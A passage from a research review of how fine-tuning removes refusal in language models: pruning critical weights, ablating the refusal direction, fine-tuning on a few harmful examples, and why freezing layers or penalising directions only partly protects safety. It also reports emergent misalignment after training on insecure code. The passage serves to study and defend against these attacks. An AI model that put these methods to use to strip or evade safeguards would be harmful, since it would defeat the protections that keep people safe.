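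Other work on natural knowledge supports the same conclusion. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly ablating these vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover by adversarial means.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, chose components by patching in both directions, so their ranking combined necessity with sufficiency. In Qwen3-8B, their method lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping 95.8% of general performance. Training the whole model to forget a similar amount kept only 87.4%. The knowledge also came back more slowly under further training, although enough training still restored part of it. Their method also steers each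 update away from directions that general abilities depend on, so these results can't be attributed to the choice of components alone.

Location therefore seems to matter more for whether an edit lasts than for whether it works at first. This is a problem for a company that wants to protect refusal by freezing weights, because fine-tuning can change the model's answers without changing the components that produce refusal. Even if the company identified those components correctly and froze them, training might still weaken refusal through many other weights. Freezing experiments can test this directly.

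## Do the parts needed for refusal predict where fine-tuning weakens it?

The parts needed for refusal predict where fine-tuning weakens it only to a limited extent. Researchers can find small sets of weights that refusal depends on. If fine-tuning weakens refusal by damaging these weights, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve refusal. However, freezing them has protected refusal only in some of the milder tests.

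### What refusal depends on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights whose removal would stop Meta's Llama 2 chat models from refusing but leave their other abilities intact. Testing billions of weights one by one was impractical, so the researchers ranked them by SNIP score, the gradient-based estimate of a removal effect described earlier. The loss used for the score measured how well a model predicted its own refusals.

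Wei and colleagues checked the ranking by deleting the top weights together. The 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests also fell from 58% to about 35%, so evidently many of the deleted weights did more than produce refusals. They then excluded the weights that also ranked highly on ordinary instructions, which left less than 3% of the model's weights to delete. Deleting these raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of those answers may have been useless for causing harm.

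Classifier accuracy was a worse guide to which parts refusal needs. In over half of the attention heads, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than deleting the weights that Wei and colleagues had isolated.

In the same year, Arditi and colleagues reported that ablating a single direction, the refusal direction mentioned earlier, suppressed refusal in each model they studied. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that several directions can each control refusal. Both findings came from changing activations, so they did not show which weights were responsible.

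*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested which weights are sufficient for refusal by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without the safety training. One pair of models was tested on 100 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model refused. Copying all its MLP weights made the other model refuse 61 of them, while copying all its attention weights made it refuse 8. Copying the MLP weights also transferred some of the safety-trained model's mistakes, and the resulting model refused 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen to reveal needless refusals.

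Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that increased refusal most. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of requests, but the effect is less concentrated in these layers than this suggests. On the 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals, while the other blocks produced between 4 and 11. In two of the six searches, layers 8 to 11 tied with other blocks on refusals and were chosen because they did better on a secondary measure.

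### Freezing the critical weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions from Alpaca while freezing the weights ranked as most important for refusal. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
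| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

After fine-tuning on 50 examples, freezing nearly half the weights made no difference, although the training data did not reward harmful answers. Even the smallest set of frozen weights probably included most of the critical 3%, because Wei and colleagues had picked those from roughly the top 5% of the same ranking.

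Freezing did help after ten examples. But freezing any large share of a model's weights leaves fewer for training to change, so freezing a random half might have given similar protection.

Wei and colleagues suggest that safety may be easy to undo because it depends on few weights, and Zong and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The freezing results fit this poorly. If fine-tuning ended refusal by damaging a small critical region, freezing that region should have helped much more than it did.

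Freezing a necessary weight can fail to protect refusal, as the two-weight model from earlier shows. Its refusal score is $10w_1 + w_2$, and deleting $w_2$ does more harm than deleting $w_1$, so based on a removal test we would freeze $w_2$. But if training pushes the score down, a basic training step changes $w_1$ ten times as much as $w_2$, because the score's slope is ten times as steep for $w_1$. Each unit of change in $w_1$ also has ten times the effect on the score, so $w_1$ accounts for about 99% (100/101) of the fall. Many optimisers even out the step sizes, but even if both weights changed equally, $w_1$ would account for 91%.

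Freezing $w_1$ would slow the fall a lot, while freezing $w_2$ would barely slow it. Even with $w_1$ frozen, training could eventually reach the same score by lowering $w_2$. A freeze that works against brief fine-tuning can therefore fail against longer fine-tuning, even when it covers the most sensitive weight.

### Freezing whole layers

Some researchers have reported better results from other ways of protecting safety-critical parts. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues identified a few consecutive middle layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. They located these layers precisely by scaling their parameters and measuring the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests, which is closer to a sensitivity test than to removal. Freezing the layers during fine-tuning preserved much of the models' safety without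 reducing performance on the new task.

The method in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also preserved safety during later fine-tuning. It separates the neurons responsible for safety from the "foundation neurons" that the model relies on more generally. According to *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), defences that freeze critical parameters are effective at maintaining basic safety but make models less adaptable.

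Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a harsher test on six chat models from four families. They fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and after 100 examples the models refused almost nothing. To locate the damage, they gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same request and copied the original's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned version. If refusal returned, the changes in later layers were not enough on their own to prevent it.

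In Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0, refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Copying activations from a harmful request at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests, while copying them at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%, close to the original model's 92 to 96%. Activations from a harmless request restored it on at most 10%, so the procedure wasn't just disrupting the harmful answer.

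Lee and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning on fresh copies of the models, freezing every layer up to about the recovery depth. For comparison, they froze the same number of layers at the end of the network. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models refused, as a range over three training runs. Before fine-tuning, every model refused more than 90%.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Other end frozen | Located layers frozen, 100 examples |
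|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% | 0–1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% | 0–2% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% | 0–3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% | 0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% | 0–1% |

At 100 harmful examples, freezing the located layers failed on all five of these models and on the sixth, OLMo-2-13B. With fewer examples, it clearly helped three models, and it helped Qwen slightly more than freezing the other end did. Freezing either end worked about equally well for Yi, so that result doesn't show that location mattered.

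The freeze also worked for Llama when five of the 100 training examples were harmful. Refusal stayed at 74 to 92%, compared with 0 to 10% without the freeze, and the model still learned the harmless task. With 15 harmful examples in 100, refusal fell to 8 to 14%. A company could therefore use a freeze like this against accidental contamination of a customer's data, but not against a customer who chooses how much harmful data to include.

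Refusal rates slightly understate the effect of the freeze. Lee and colleagues also used a separate safety classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. On OLMo-2-13B, freezing the located layers reduced the share of harmful answers after 100 examples from 89–95% to 23–63%, while freezing the other end hardly changed it. Across the six models, 30% of answers after the freeze were judged not harmful but contained no standard refusal phrase, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Two-thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. Some repeated the request and then called it illegal, which doesn't help the person asking but would not be counted as a refusal.

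Lee and colleagues also tested freezing the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for four other models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the models refused 0 to 19% of requests, and freezing an equally wide band elsewhere worked about as well. Li, Yao and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions and on data that plants a hidden trigger, not directly on harmful answers, so the two sets of results are compatible. Together they suggest that the original success depended on the kind of fine-tuning.

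### Where the damage went

Lee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen and located the damage again. In Llama, the recovery depth stayed at layer 15 when they froze only layers 0 to 5. It moved to layer 27 or 28 when they froze layers 0 to 17, and to layer 29 or 30 when they froze layers 0 to 23.

The recovery depth had to move somewhat, because the frozen layers are identical in the original and fine-tuned models. Copying those layers' activations from one model to the other changes nothing, so refusal can only return above the frozen region. In three of the other models, the new recovery depth was only two or three layers above that region, which is weak evidence that the damage moved. Llama's ten-layer gap is much harder to explain this way.

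Lee and colleagues also copied activations in the opposite direction, from the damaged Llama into the original. Copying them at layer 28 stopped the original from refusing at all, whereas activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 78 to 85%. The results in both directions therefore indicate that the new damage is in the later layers.

Removal tests on the original models did not predict the recovery depth. Ablating the refusal direction throughout a model lowered refusal from 92–99% to 2–6%, much as Arditi and colleagues had found, so the direction was necessary for refusal. Lee and colleagues then used ablations to find the last layer that writes this direction into the residual stream. This layer was above the recovery depth in two models and below it in two, with a rank correlation of zero, though four models are too few to rule out a relationship.

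Restoring the refusal direction didn't reliably undo the damage either. In the fine-tuned Llama, adding it back raised refusal to 37% at best, compared with 92% in the original. In Qwen it raised refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests. Fine-tuning affected this direction 2.1 to 2.5 times as much as a random one, but the residual stream has thousands of directions, so most of the change must have been in others.

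The amount of change in each layer was no better at predicting where fine-tuning weakens refusal. As the number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 100, the weight changes shifted towards later layers in all four models Lee and colleagues measured, but the average recovery depth stayed the same.

### New routes, backup parts or poor localisation?

At least three things could explain why freezing fails. Training may stop refusal in a new way, refusal may involve backup parts that removal tests miss, or researchers may have frozen the wrong parts.

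The backup explanation is the weakest of the three. Self-repair can hide important components from a removal test, as it did in the circuit for names, but a backup that can produce a behaviour alone makes that behaviour harder to lose. In the earlier example, two attention heads each add 3 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the total is above zero. If one head is frozen and training reduces the other's contribution to zero, the model still refuses. To stop refusal, training has to push that contribution to −3 or lower, so that the head opposes refusal. Removing the head from the original model would not have revealed this possibility, because removal only shows what happens when its contribution is zero.

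Poor localisation remains plausible in some cases. Wei and colleagues chose weights with a one-point gradient estimate, which can badly misjudge the effect of removing them. They also did not locate the damage again after freezing those weights. The published safety layers gave no more protection against harmful fine-tuning than other layers did, as we would expect if they were the wrong layers for that purpose.

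Poor localisation is a less plausible explanation for the Llama results. Freezing the located layers preserved nearly all refusal after training on five harmful examples, while freezing the other end preserved little, so the location was informative. When nothing was frozen, fine-tuning changed the later layers too, but restoring the original activations at layer 15 still brought refusal back, which should not have happened if the changes to those later layers had caused its loss. Once the earlier layers were frozen, changes to the later ones were enough to stop refusal. Training also changed each unfrozen matrix by 57% more on average, although the total change to the model was smaller.

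The evidence therefore favours the explanation that fine-tuning uses new routes, at least for Llama. Wei and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their own results but did not test it. Lee and colleagues tested a full series of frozen regions on only one model, and they did not trace what the altered layers do. Those layers might stop responding to a refusal signal that is still present, or add a signal that opposes it.

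After fine-tuning, a classifier trained on the original models' activations usually still gave harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones. We can infer little about refusal from this, because a similar classifier worked almost as well on models that had never had safety training.

Refusal also seems to depend on every stage of processing between the request and the first word of the answer. In the original models, ablating the refusal direction at only the final layer eliminated refusal. A removal test would therefore find something necessary at almost any depth, so it gives little help in choosing what to freeze. In four of the six models, refusal fell to 13% or less even when fine-tuning could change only the last layer. The other two, both OLMo models, still refused 66 to 96% of requests.

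In their main freezing tests, Lee and colleagues trained only matrices in the attention heads, as Cao and colleagues mostly did with harmless data. Refusal nearly disappeared even though every MLP weight stayed fixed. Zong and colleagues found that MLP weights were mainly responsible for refusal in the models they studied. If that is also true of the models that Lee and Cao and their colleagues trained, fine-tuning can stop refusal without changing any of the weights that mainly produce it. Similarly, in fact editing, changing weights other than those that stored a fact could change a model's answer.

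### Spreading refusal through the model

Another possible defence is to make refusal depend less on any particular part. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, identified the neurons that seemed most critical for safety and gradually switched them off while training the model to prefer safe answers, so the model had to learn to refuse without them. They switched the neurons back on at the end of training.

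The resulting models withstood removal much better. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for specific and convincing help. When they disabled critical neurons in Llama-3-8B, the score was 0.81 for the original model and 0.11 for the retrained one. When they ablated the refusal direction instead, the scores were 0.75 and 0.05.

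The choice of which neurons to switch off during training mattered. In Gemma-2-2B, the same amount of extra safety training reduced the score under the first attack from 0.71 to 0.52 with nothing switched off, to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and to 0.23 with the critical ones switched off. General abilities mostly changed little, and the four retrained models refused harmless requests about as rarely as before.

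This shows that a network can learn to refuse in other ways when training cannot use the original neurons. Lee and colleagues found that training can also stop refusal in other ways when it cannot alter the original layers. But Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study, so their results don't show whether the retrained models would keep refusing after fine-tuning.

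That experiment would be a good test of whether removal effects help explain how fine-tuning weakens refusal. If refusal is fragile because it depends on a few critical parts, the retrained models should keep refusing for longer than the originals under the same fine-tuning. If fine-tuning instead adds something that opposes refusal, spreading refusal out might help very little, even though removing any one part would no longer do much harm.

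## Do sensitivity measures predict changes in safety-relevant behaviour better?

Sensitivity helps to explain why a little training can end refusal, but there is not much evidence yet that it predicts the loss of refusal better than removal effects do. Researchers seem not to have compared the two directly. Many studies that report a link between sensitivity and the loss of refusal measured sensitivity after fine-tuning, or needed the finished weight change to calculate it, so their results could not have forecast what happened to the model.

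### The safety basin

One simple way to measure sensitivity is to add random noise to all the weights at once. Peng, Chen and colleagues did this to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They picked a random direction, scaled it to the size of each layer's weights, and moved the weights along it by a fraction α, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of its overall size. At each value of α, they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model answered.

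The models kept refusing while their weights stayed close to the original, in a flat region that Peng and colleagues call the safety basin. Beyond a certain distance, they stopped refusing almost completely, in nearly a single step. General abilities instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

They turned this into a score, VISAGE, which is roughly the average share of harmful requests a model refuses when α varies randomly between −0.5 and 0.5. The score can be computed before fine-tuning and without knowing the training data, so it is a real forecast. They tested it by fine-tuning two of the models on harmful examples.

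| | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE score | 85.3 | 73.3 |
| Harmful requests answered before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| After 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but with only two models, a useless score would get the order right half the time. The ordinary refusal test before fine-tuning also gave the same order. More strikingly, the basin helped very little. Both models tolerated a lot of random noise, yet fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to make them answer more than 85% of harmful requests.

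Peng and colleagues describe fine-tuning as dragging the model out of the basin. They could not show this on a map drawn along random directions, because the path of training is almost at right angles to any random direction, so they redrew the map along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. A later paper, *AsFT* (2025), also defines the basin by random directions. A basin that looks wide on such a map may be very narrow in the direction of training.

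### Why random changes do so little

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain this with Fisher information. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to all the weights, the damage to a behaviour is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\mathsf T} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$ extends the Fisher information of single weights to every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives the curvature along one of them. A step of length $\eta$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ does damage of $\tfrac12\lambda\eta^2$. A step of the same length in a random direction does, on average, $\tfrac12\eta^2$ times the mean curvature of all the directions.

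A model's average sensitivity can be tiny even if a small change in a particular direction would ruin it. Suppose a model has a billion weights, with a curvature of 1,000 in ten directions and zero in all the others. The mean curvature is 0.00001. A step of length 0.1 along one of the ten directions does damage of 5, while a random step of the same length does 0.00000005 on average. The random step would have to be 10,000 times as long to do the same damage.

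When Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers, a few directions dominated. An estimate from 100 answers will not show many more than 100 sharp directions, but the curvature fell off steeply even among the directions it could show.

It is less obvious why training on, say, mathematics would move a model along these directions, since training steps unrelated to safety should resemble random ones. Springer and colleagues argue that training can start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. Suppose the loss for the new task is $-x-xy$, where $x$ is a harmless direction and $y$ a sensitive one, and both start at zero. The slope for $y$ is $-x$, so training at first moves only $x$. As $x$ grows in proportion to training time $t$, training starts to move $y$ too, by about $t^2/2$. The damage, $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, then grows as $t^4$. Doubling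 the training time multiplies the damage by 16, which would make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

They prove that the damage grows at least this fast early in training if the task's curvature links the two directions, as the term $xy$ does here. It is not known whether real fine-tuning tasks have this property, because they found that calculating the link for a language model would take too much computation. Their description of the damage as "structurally inevitable" applies only to tasks with this property.

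### Overlap with the sensitive directions

They could measure how far finished fine-tuning had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and scored each resulting weight change with the formula above, leaving out the factor of a half. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

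When all the weights were trained, the overlap score separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, with one exception. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, training on the three ordinary datasets led to average harm ratings of 1.4 to 1.8. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which contain no harmful requests, led to 3.7 and 3.8, and openly harmful data led to 4.5. The two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data. With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harm clearly.

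Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. They measured the sensitivity in advance, but the score also requires the weight change, and anyone who has that can test the fine-tuned model directly. Because the score rises with the size of the change in any sensitive direction, it would be useful to know how well size alone separates the seven datasets.

Measuring during training would be a compromise. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how far the weights drift towards "danger directions", which might let someone stop training before the damage is complete.

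### Forecasts from the training data

Slopes can give a genuine forecast if they are used to compare training examples. A training step on example $A$ changes the loss on example $B$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $B$ is a harmful answer and the product of the two gradients is large and positive, training on $A$ makes the harmful answer more likely, however innocent $A$ looks. He and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to find the harmless examples that do most damage to safety.

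*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports the reverse test, which selected the examples predicted to do the least damage. The researchers ranked ordinary instructions from Alpaca with He and colleagues' method and with a second gradient-based one, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered after fine-tuning.

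| Model before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | 100 "safest", He's method | 100 "safest", second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76% | 53% | 67% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83% | 54% | 62% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63% | 55% | 71% |

In five of the six comparisons, the examples chosen in advance did less harm than random ones. The choice of examples also made a difference when Springer and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients best matched harmful data gave an average harmfulness rating of 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random examples. With LoRA there was no such difference (1.18 and 1.31).

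This is some of the best evidence that a sensitivity measured before training can predict a change in refusal. The prediction is only partial, because even the "safest" examples left the models answering more than half of the harmful requests. The measure also ranks training data, not parts of the network. But the product of two gradients is a sum over all the weights, so researchers could split it by component and check whether changes to the components with the largest shares are what weaken refusal.

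### Sharper after training

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also looked for the part of the network where harmless fine-tuning affects safety. The researchers estimated Fisher information for each weight matrix in each layer, once with refusals as the target answers and once with correct answers to science questions. They defined a matrix's sharpness as the curvature along its most curved direction.

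Before extra safety training, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusal, compared with 27% for science. Extra safety training on 10,000 examples reduced the sharpness for refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples reduced it further in the middle layers but increased it at the end of the network. In the last layer, the sharpness of the MLP block's output matrix rose to 11.2 times its previous value for refusal, but only 1.2 times for science.

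The second measurement came after refusal had already failed, so it describes the change and does not predict it. The measurement from before fine-tuning would have been misleading. A hundredfold fall in sharpness suggests a much sturdier model, but the share of harmful requests it answered still rose from 0% to 60%, compared with a rise from 6% to 75% for the version without the extra safety training.

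The rise in sharpness might also be partly an effect of the fall in refusals. The researchers measured sharpness with the empirical Fisher, which squares the slopes for fixed target answers. If a model either refuses, with probability $p$, or complies, the squared slope for a refusal is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. A fall in $p$ from 0.99 to 0.6 therefore multiplies the squared slope by 1,600, even if the weights affect the model's preference for refusing as strongly as before. But this should increase sharpness throughout the network, so it doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter.

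The researchers then patched activations in both directions between the models before and after fine-tuning. They measured the gap between the logits of the most likely refusal word and the most likely compliance word at the start of the answer. Copying the safe model's residual stream after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the gap. The reverse patch turned the safe model's preference for refusing into a preference for complying.

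The 96.9% figure is weak evidence of where the damage was, because a patch after the last layer would restore almost any behaviour. The smaller effect of patches in earlier layers is more informative, because it means that the changed later layers could still weaken refusal when they received healthy activations. In the freezing experiments on the same Llama model, by contrast, restoring activations at layer 15 of 32 brought most refusals back. Those experiments used harmful examples and trained only attention weights, so the location of the damage probably depends on the kind of training.

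### Are the sensitive directions specific to safety?

If a model also needs its sensitive directions to learn other things, protecting them will limit what it can learn. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. Other researchers had proposed such directions as a "safety subspace" that fine-tuning should avoid.

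They fine-tuned the safe models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay within the subspace. As controls, they kept the part within a random selection of the same directions, or within the directions of a random matrix. For both mathematics and harmful data, the share of the change inside the safety subspace grew with the size of the subspace, as it did for the controls, so the changes from harmful training were not concentrated in the safety subspace.

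Changes within the subspace had somewhat more effect than equally large changes elsewhere, but they made the models better at mathematics as well as more harmful. The difference in harmfulness was sometimes small. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, keeping the top three-quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness rating of 3.66, compared with about 3.55 for both controls.

Next, they fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and deleted the part of the resulting change that lay inside the subspace. Both harmfulness and mathematical ability declined, whereas deleting a safety subspace should have reduced only harmfulness. Deleting the top directions reduced mathematical ability more than deleting random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

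This is strong evidence against one way of finding safety directions, but it conflicts less with the Fisher results than it seems to. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by how far safety training had moved the weights, and a large movement can have little effect on behaviour. For example, *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) found that ablating the second-largest direction of change in Llama's activations had almost no effect on refusal. Directions chosen by curvature on refusals might be more specific. But refusal and mathematics can both be very sensitive to the same direction, and then no choice of directions would separate them.

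### Protecting directions during training

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by moving a model along a few sensitive directions, then blocking that movement should preserve refusal. Asif and Amiri (2026) tried this in activation space with *RefusalGuard*, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small edits to the residual stream. They first extracted the directions that control refusal in the model, then added a penalty to the loss for any part of an edit that lies along them.

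They fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples and compared RefusalGuard with LoRA and two existing defences, Circuit Breakers and RepBend. The ranges below cover Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Attacks counted as successful | Answers given the highest harmfulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 68–75% | 66–69% |
| Circuit Breakers | 22–30% | 33–39% |
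| RepBend | 11–18% | 27–31% |
| RefusalGuard | 1–3% | 21–35% |

Asif and Amiri emphasise the first measure, on which RefusalGuard almost eliminated the problem. On the second, it still removed about half or more of the most harmful answers, but it no longer clearly beat RepBend, which did better on one of the three sets of requests in both models. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since at least a fifth of RefusalGuard's answers received the worst rating while at most 3% counted as successful attacks. RefusalGuard also had lower accuracy on school mathematics, at 67% for Llama and 60% for Gemma, compared with 76% and 71% under LoRA.

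The same training without the penalty quickly damaged refusal, so the penalty evidently had an effect. The main results lack a control that penalises an equal number of random directions, which is needed to show that the choice of directions mattered.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, worked on a milder problem, in which training on harmless reasoning problems makes a model less safe. In each layer $\ell$ they took the average difference between the original model's activations on refusals and on compliant answers to 520 harmful requests. This gave a safety direction $\hat S_\ell$. During fine-tuning they penalised movement along it:

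$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big[(h_\ell - h_\ell^{\text{original}})\cdot\hat S_\ell\big]^2$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation in layer $\ell$, $M$ is the set of protected layers and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the share of 300 harmful requests that the models fulfilled.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
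|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

The penalty removed the whole increase in both models. Scores on a test of graduate-level science fell by 2 to 4 points compared with the original models, while scores on competition mathematics were mostly similar or better. The problem, as Zhu and colleagues define it, arose only in these two settings. It did not arise in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, in two models from other families or with a different mathematics dataset.

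In the smaller model, Zhu and colleagues first protected layers 20 to 26, where ordinary fine-tuning had most changed the response to harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Movement along the safety direction nearly vanished in those layers but continued in later ones, and the model stayed unsafe. Fine-tuning had bypassed the protected layers, much as it did in the freezing experiments. Safety returned only when they protected layers 19 to 32.

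So they found the safety directions before training, but chose the layers by examining models that had already become unsafe. They also measured, for each request, how far ordinary fine-tuning had moved the activations away from the safety direction. Responses to requests with larger shifts tended to become more harmful, with rank correlations of 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger. These correlations are moderate at best, and they too rely on measurements made after training.

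In the larger model, the penalty may have worked partly by blocking the new behaviour itself. Most of the harm after ordinary fine-tuning came in answers with long chains of reasoning, and the penalised model wrote fewer such answers.

Neither experiment can show that sensitivity is a better guide than ablation, because each one protected directions such as the refusal direction, which matters under either measure. A fairer test would find one set of directions by ablation and another by small perturbations, then protect each set in turn.

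Another approach is to make fine-tuning avoid sharp regions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested ASAM, a method that favours weights around which the fine-tuning loss is flat. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that six model versions answered was 8 to 54 percentage points lower with ASAM. After 5,000 examples, the difference ranged from 23 points lower to 2 points higher. ASAM flattens the loss for the new task, not for refusal, so it tests the idea only indirectly.

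### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can affect much more than refusal. After Betley and colleagues trained a large language model to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws, it also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the effect was most robust in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in smaller ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between the effect and model size across eight open models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets.

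There are at least two explanations of what goes wrong. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the model acquires something like a new character, on the grounds that it keeps its abilities while its behaviour changes consistently across subjects. Giordani (2025), as summarised in *In-Training Defenses*, argues that narrow training erodes the model's existing safety by interfering with an internal mechanism that many behaviours share.

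Both accounts suggest that different kinds of bad training might move a model in the same direction, and some evidence supports this. In 2025 Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that emergently misaligned models converge on a common linear direction in activation space, as Zhu and colleagues note. The same year, OpenAI researchers attributed emergent misalignment to shifts in "persona features". They found these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, each active on only some texts. *In-Training Defenses* describes a finding that a small number of features was enough to cause the misalignment in an original model or reduce it in a fine-tuned one.

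Steering of this kind tests sensitivity, since it shows that behaviour responds when someone pushes the activations along a direction. But researchers need some misaligned models before they can find a direction that those models share. Springer and colleagues similarly criticise the persona features because finding the troublesome ones requires test questions that already reveal the problem. A direction found in one model could still help forecast what training will do to another, which is more plausible because the directions recur.

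Anthropic's work on persona vectors, also from 2025, linked directions to particular character traits. The further fine-tuning shifted a model along a trait's direction, the more the trait tended to change, as we would expect if these directions matter. But the shift exists only after training, so using it to forecast the change requires estimating it from the training data.

Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it bad in general. A model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if an extra loss term penalises changes to its output distribution. Without that term, training tends to produce general bad behaviour, which achieves a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations. Low sensitivity seems to help the bad behaviour, because a solution that tolerates small changes should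 be easier for training to reach and keep. Measuring the sensitivity of the original model's good behaviour would miss this, because it gives no information about the alternatives that training might find.

### Susceptibilities

Researchers in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights work equally well, have developed a measure that does take the training data into account. This measure, called a susceptibility, is the response of some property of a network to a slight change in its training data. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies it to individual components of small language models.

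The theory replaces the single trained network with a whole distribution of networks close to it, in which a set of weights $w$ becomes exponentially less likely as its loss $L(w)$ rises. Let $\phi(w)$ be the property of interest. If a small amount $\varepsilon$ of new data changes the loss to $L+\varepsilon\,\Delta L$, the average of $\phi$ over the distribution changes at the rate

$$\chi = \frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{d\varepsilon} = -k\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$$

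where $k$ sets how strongly the distribution favours a low loss. The covariance involves only the distribution for the original data. Researchers can therefore estimate the response to new data without training on it, by sampling slightly altered copies of the network and checking whether $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ rise and fall together.

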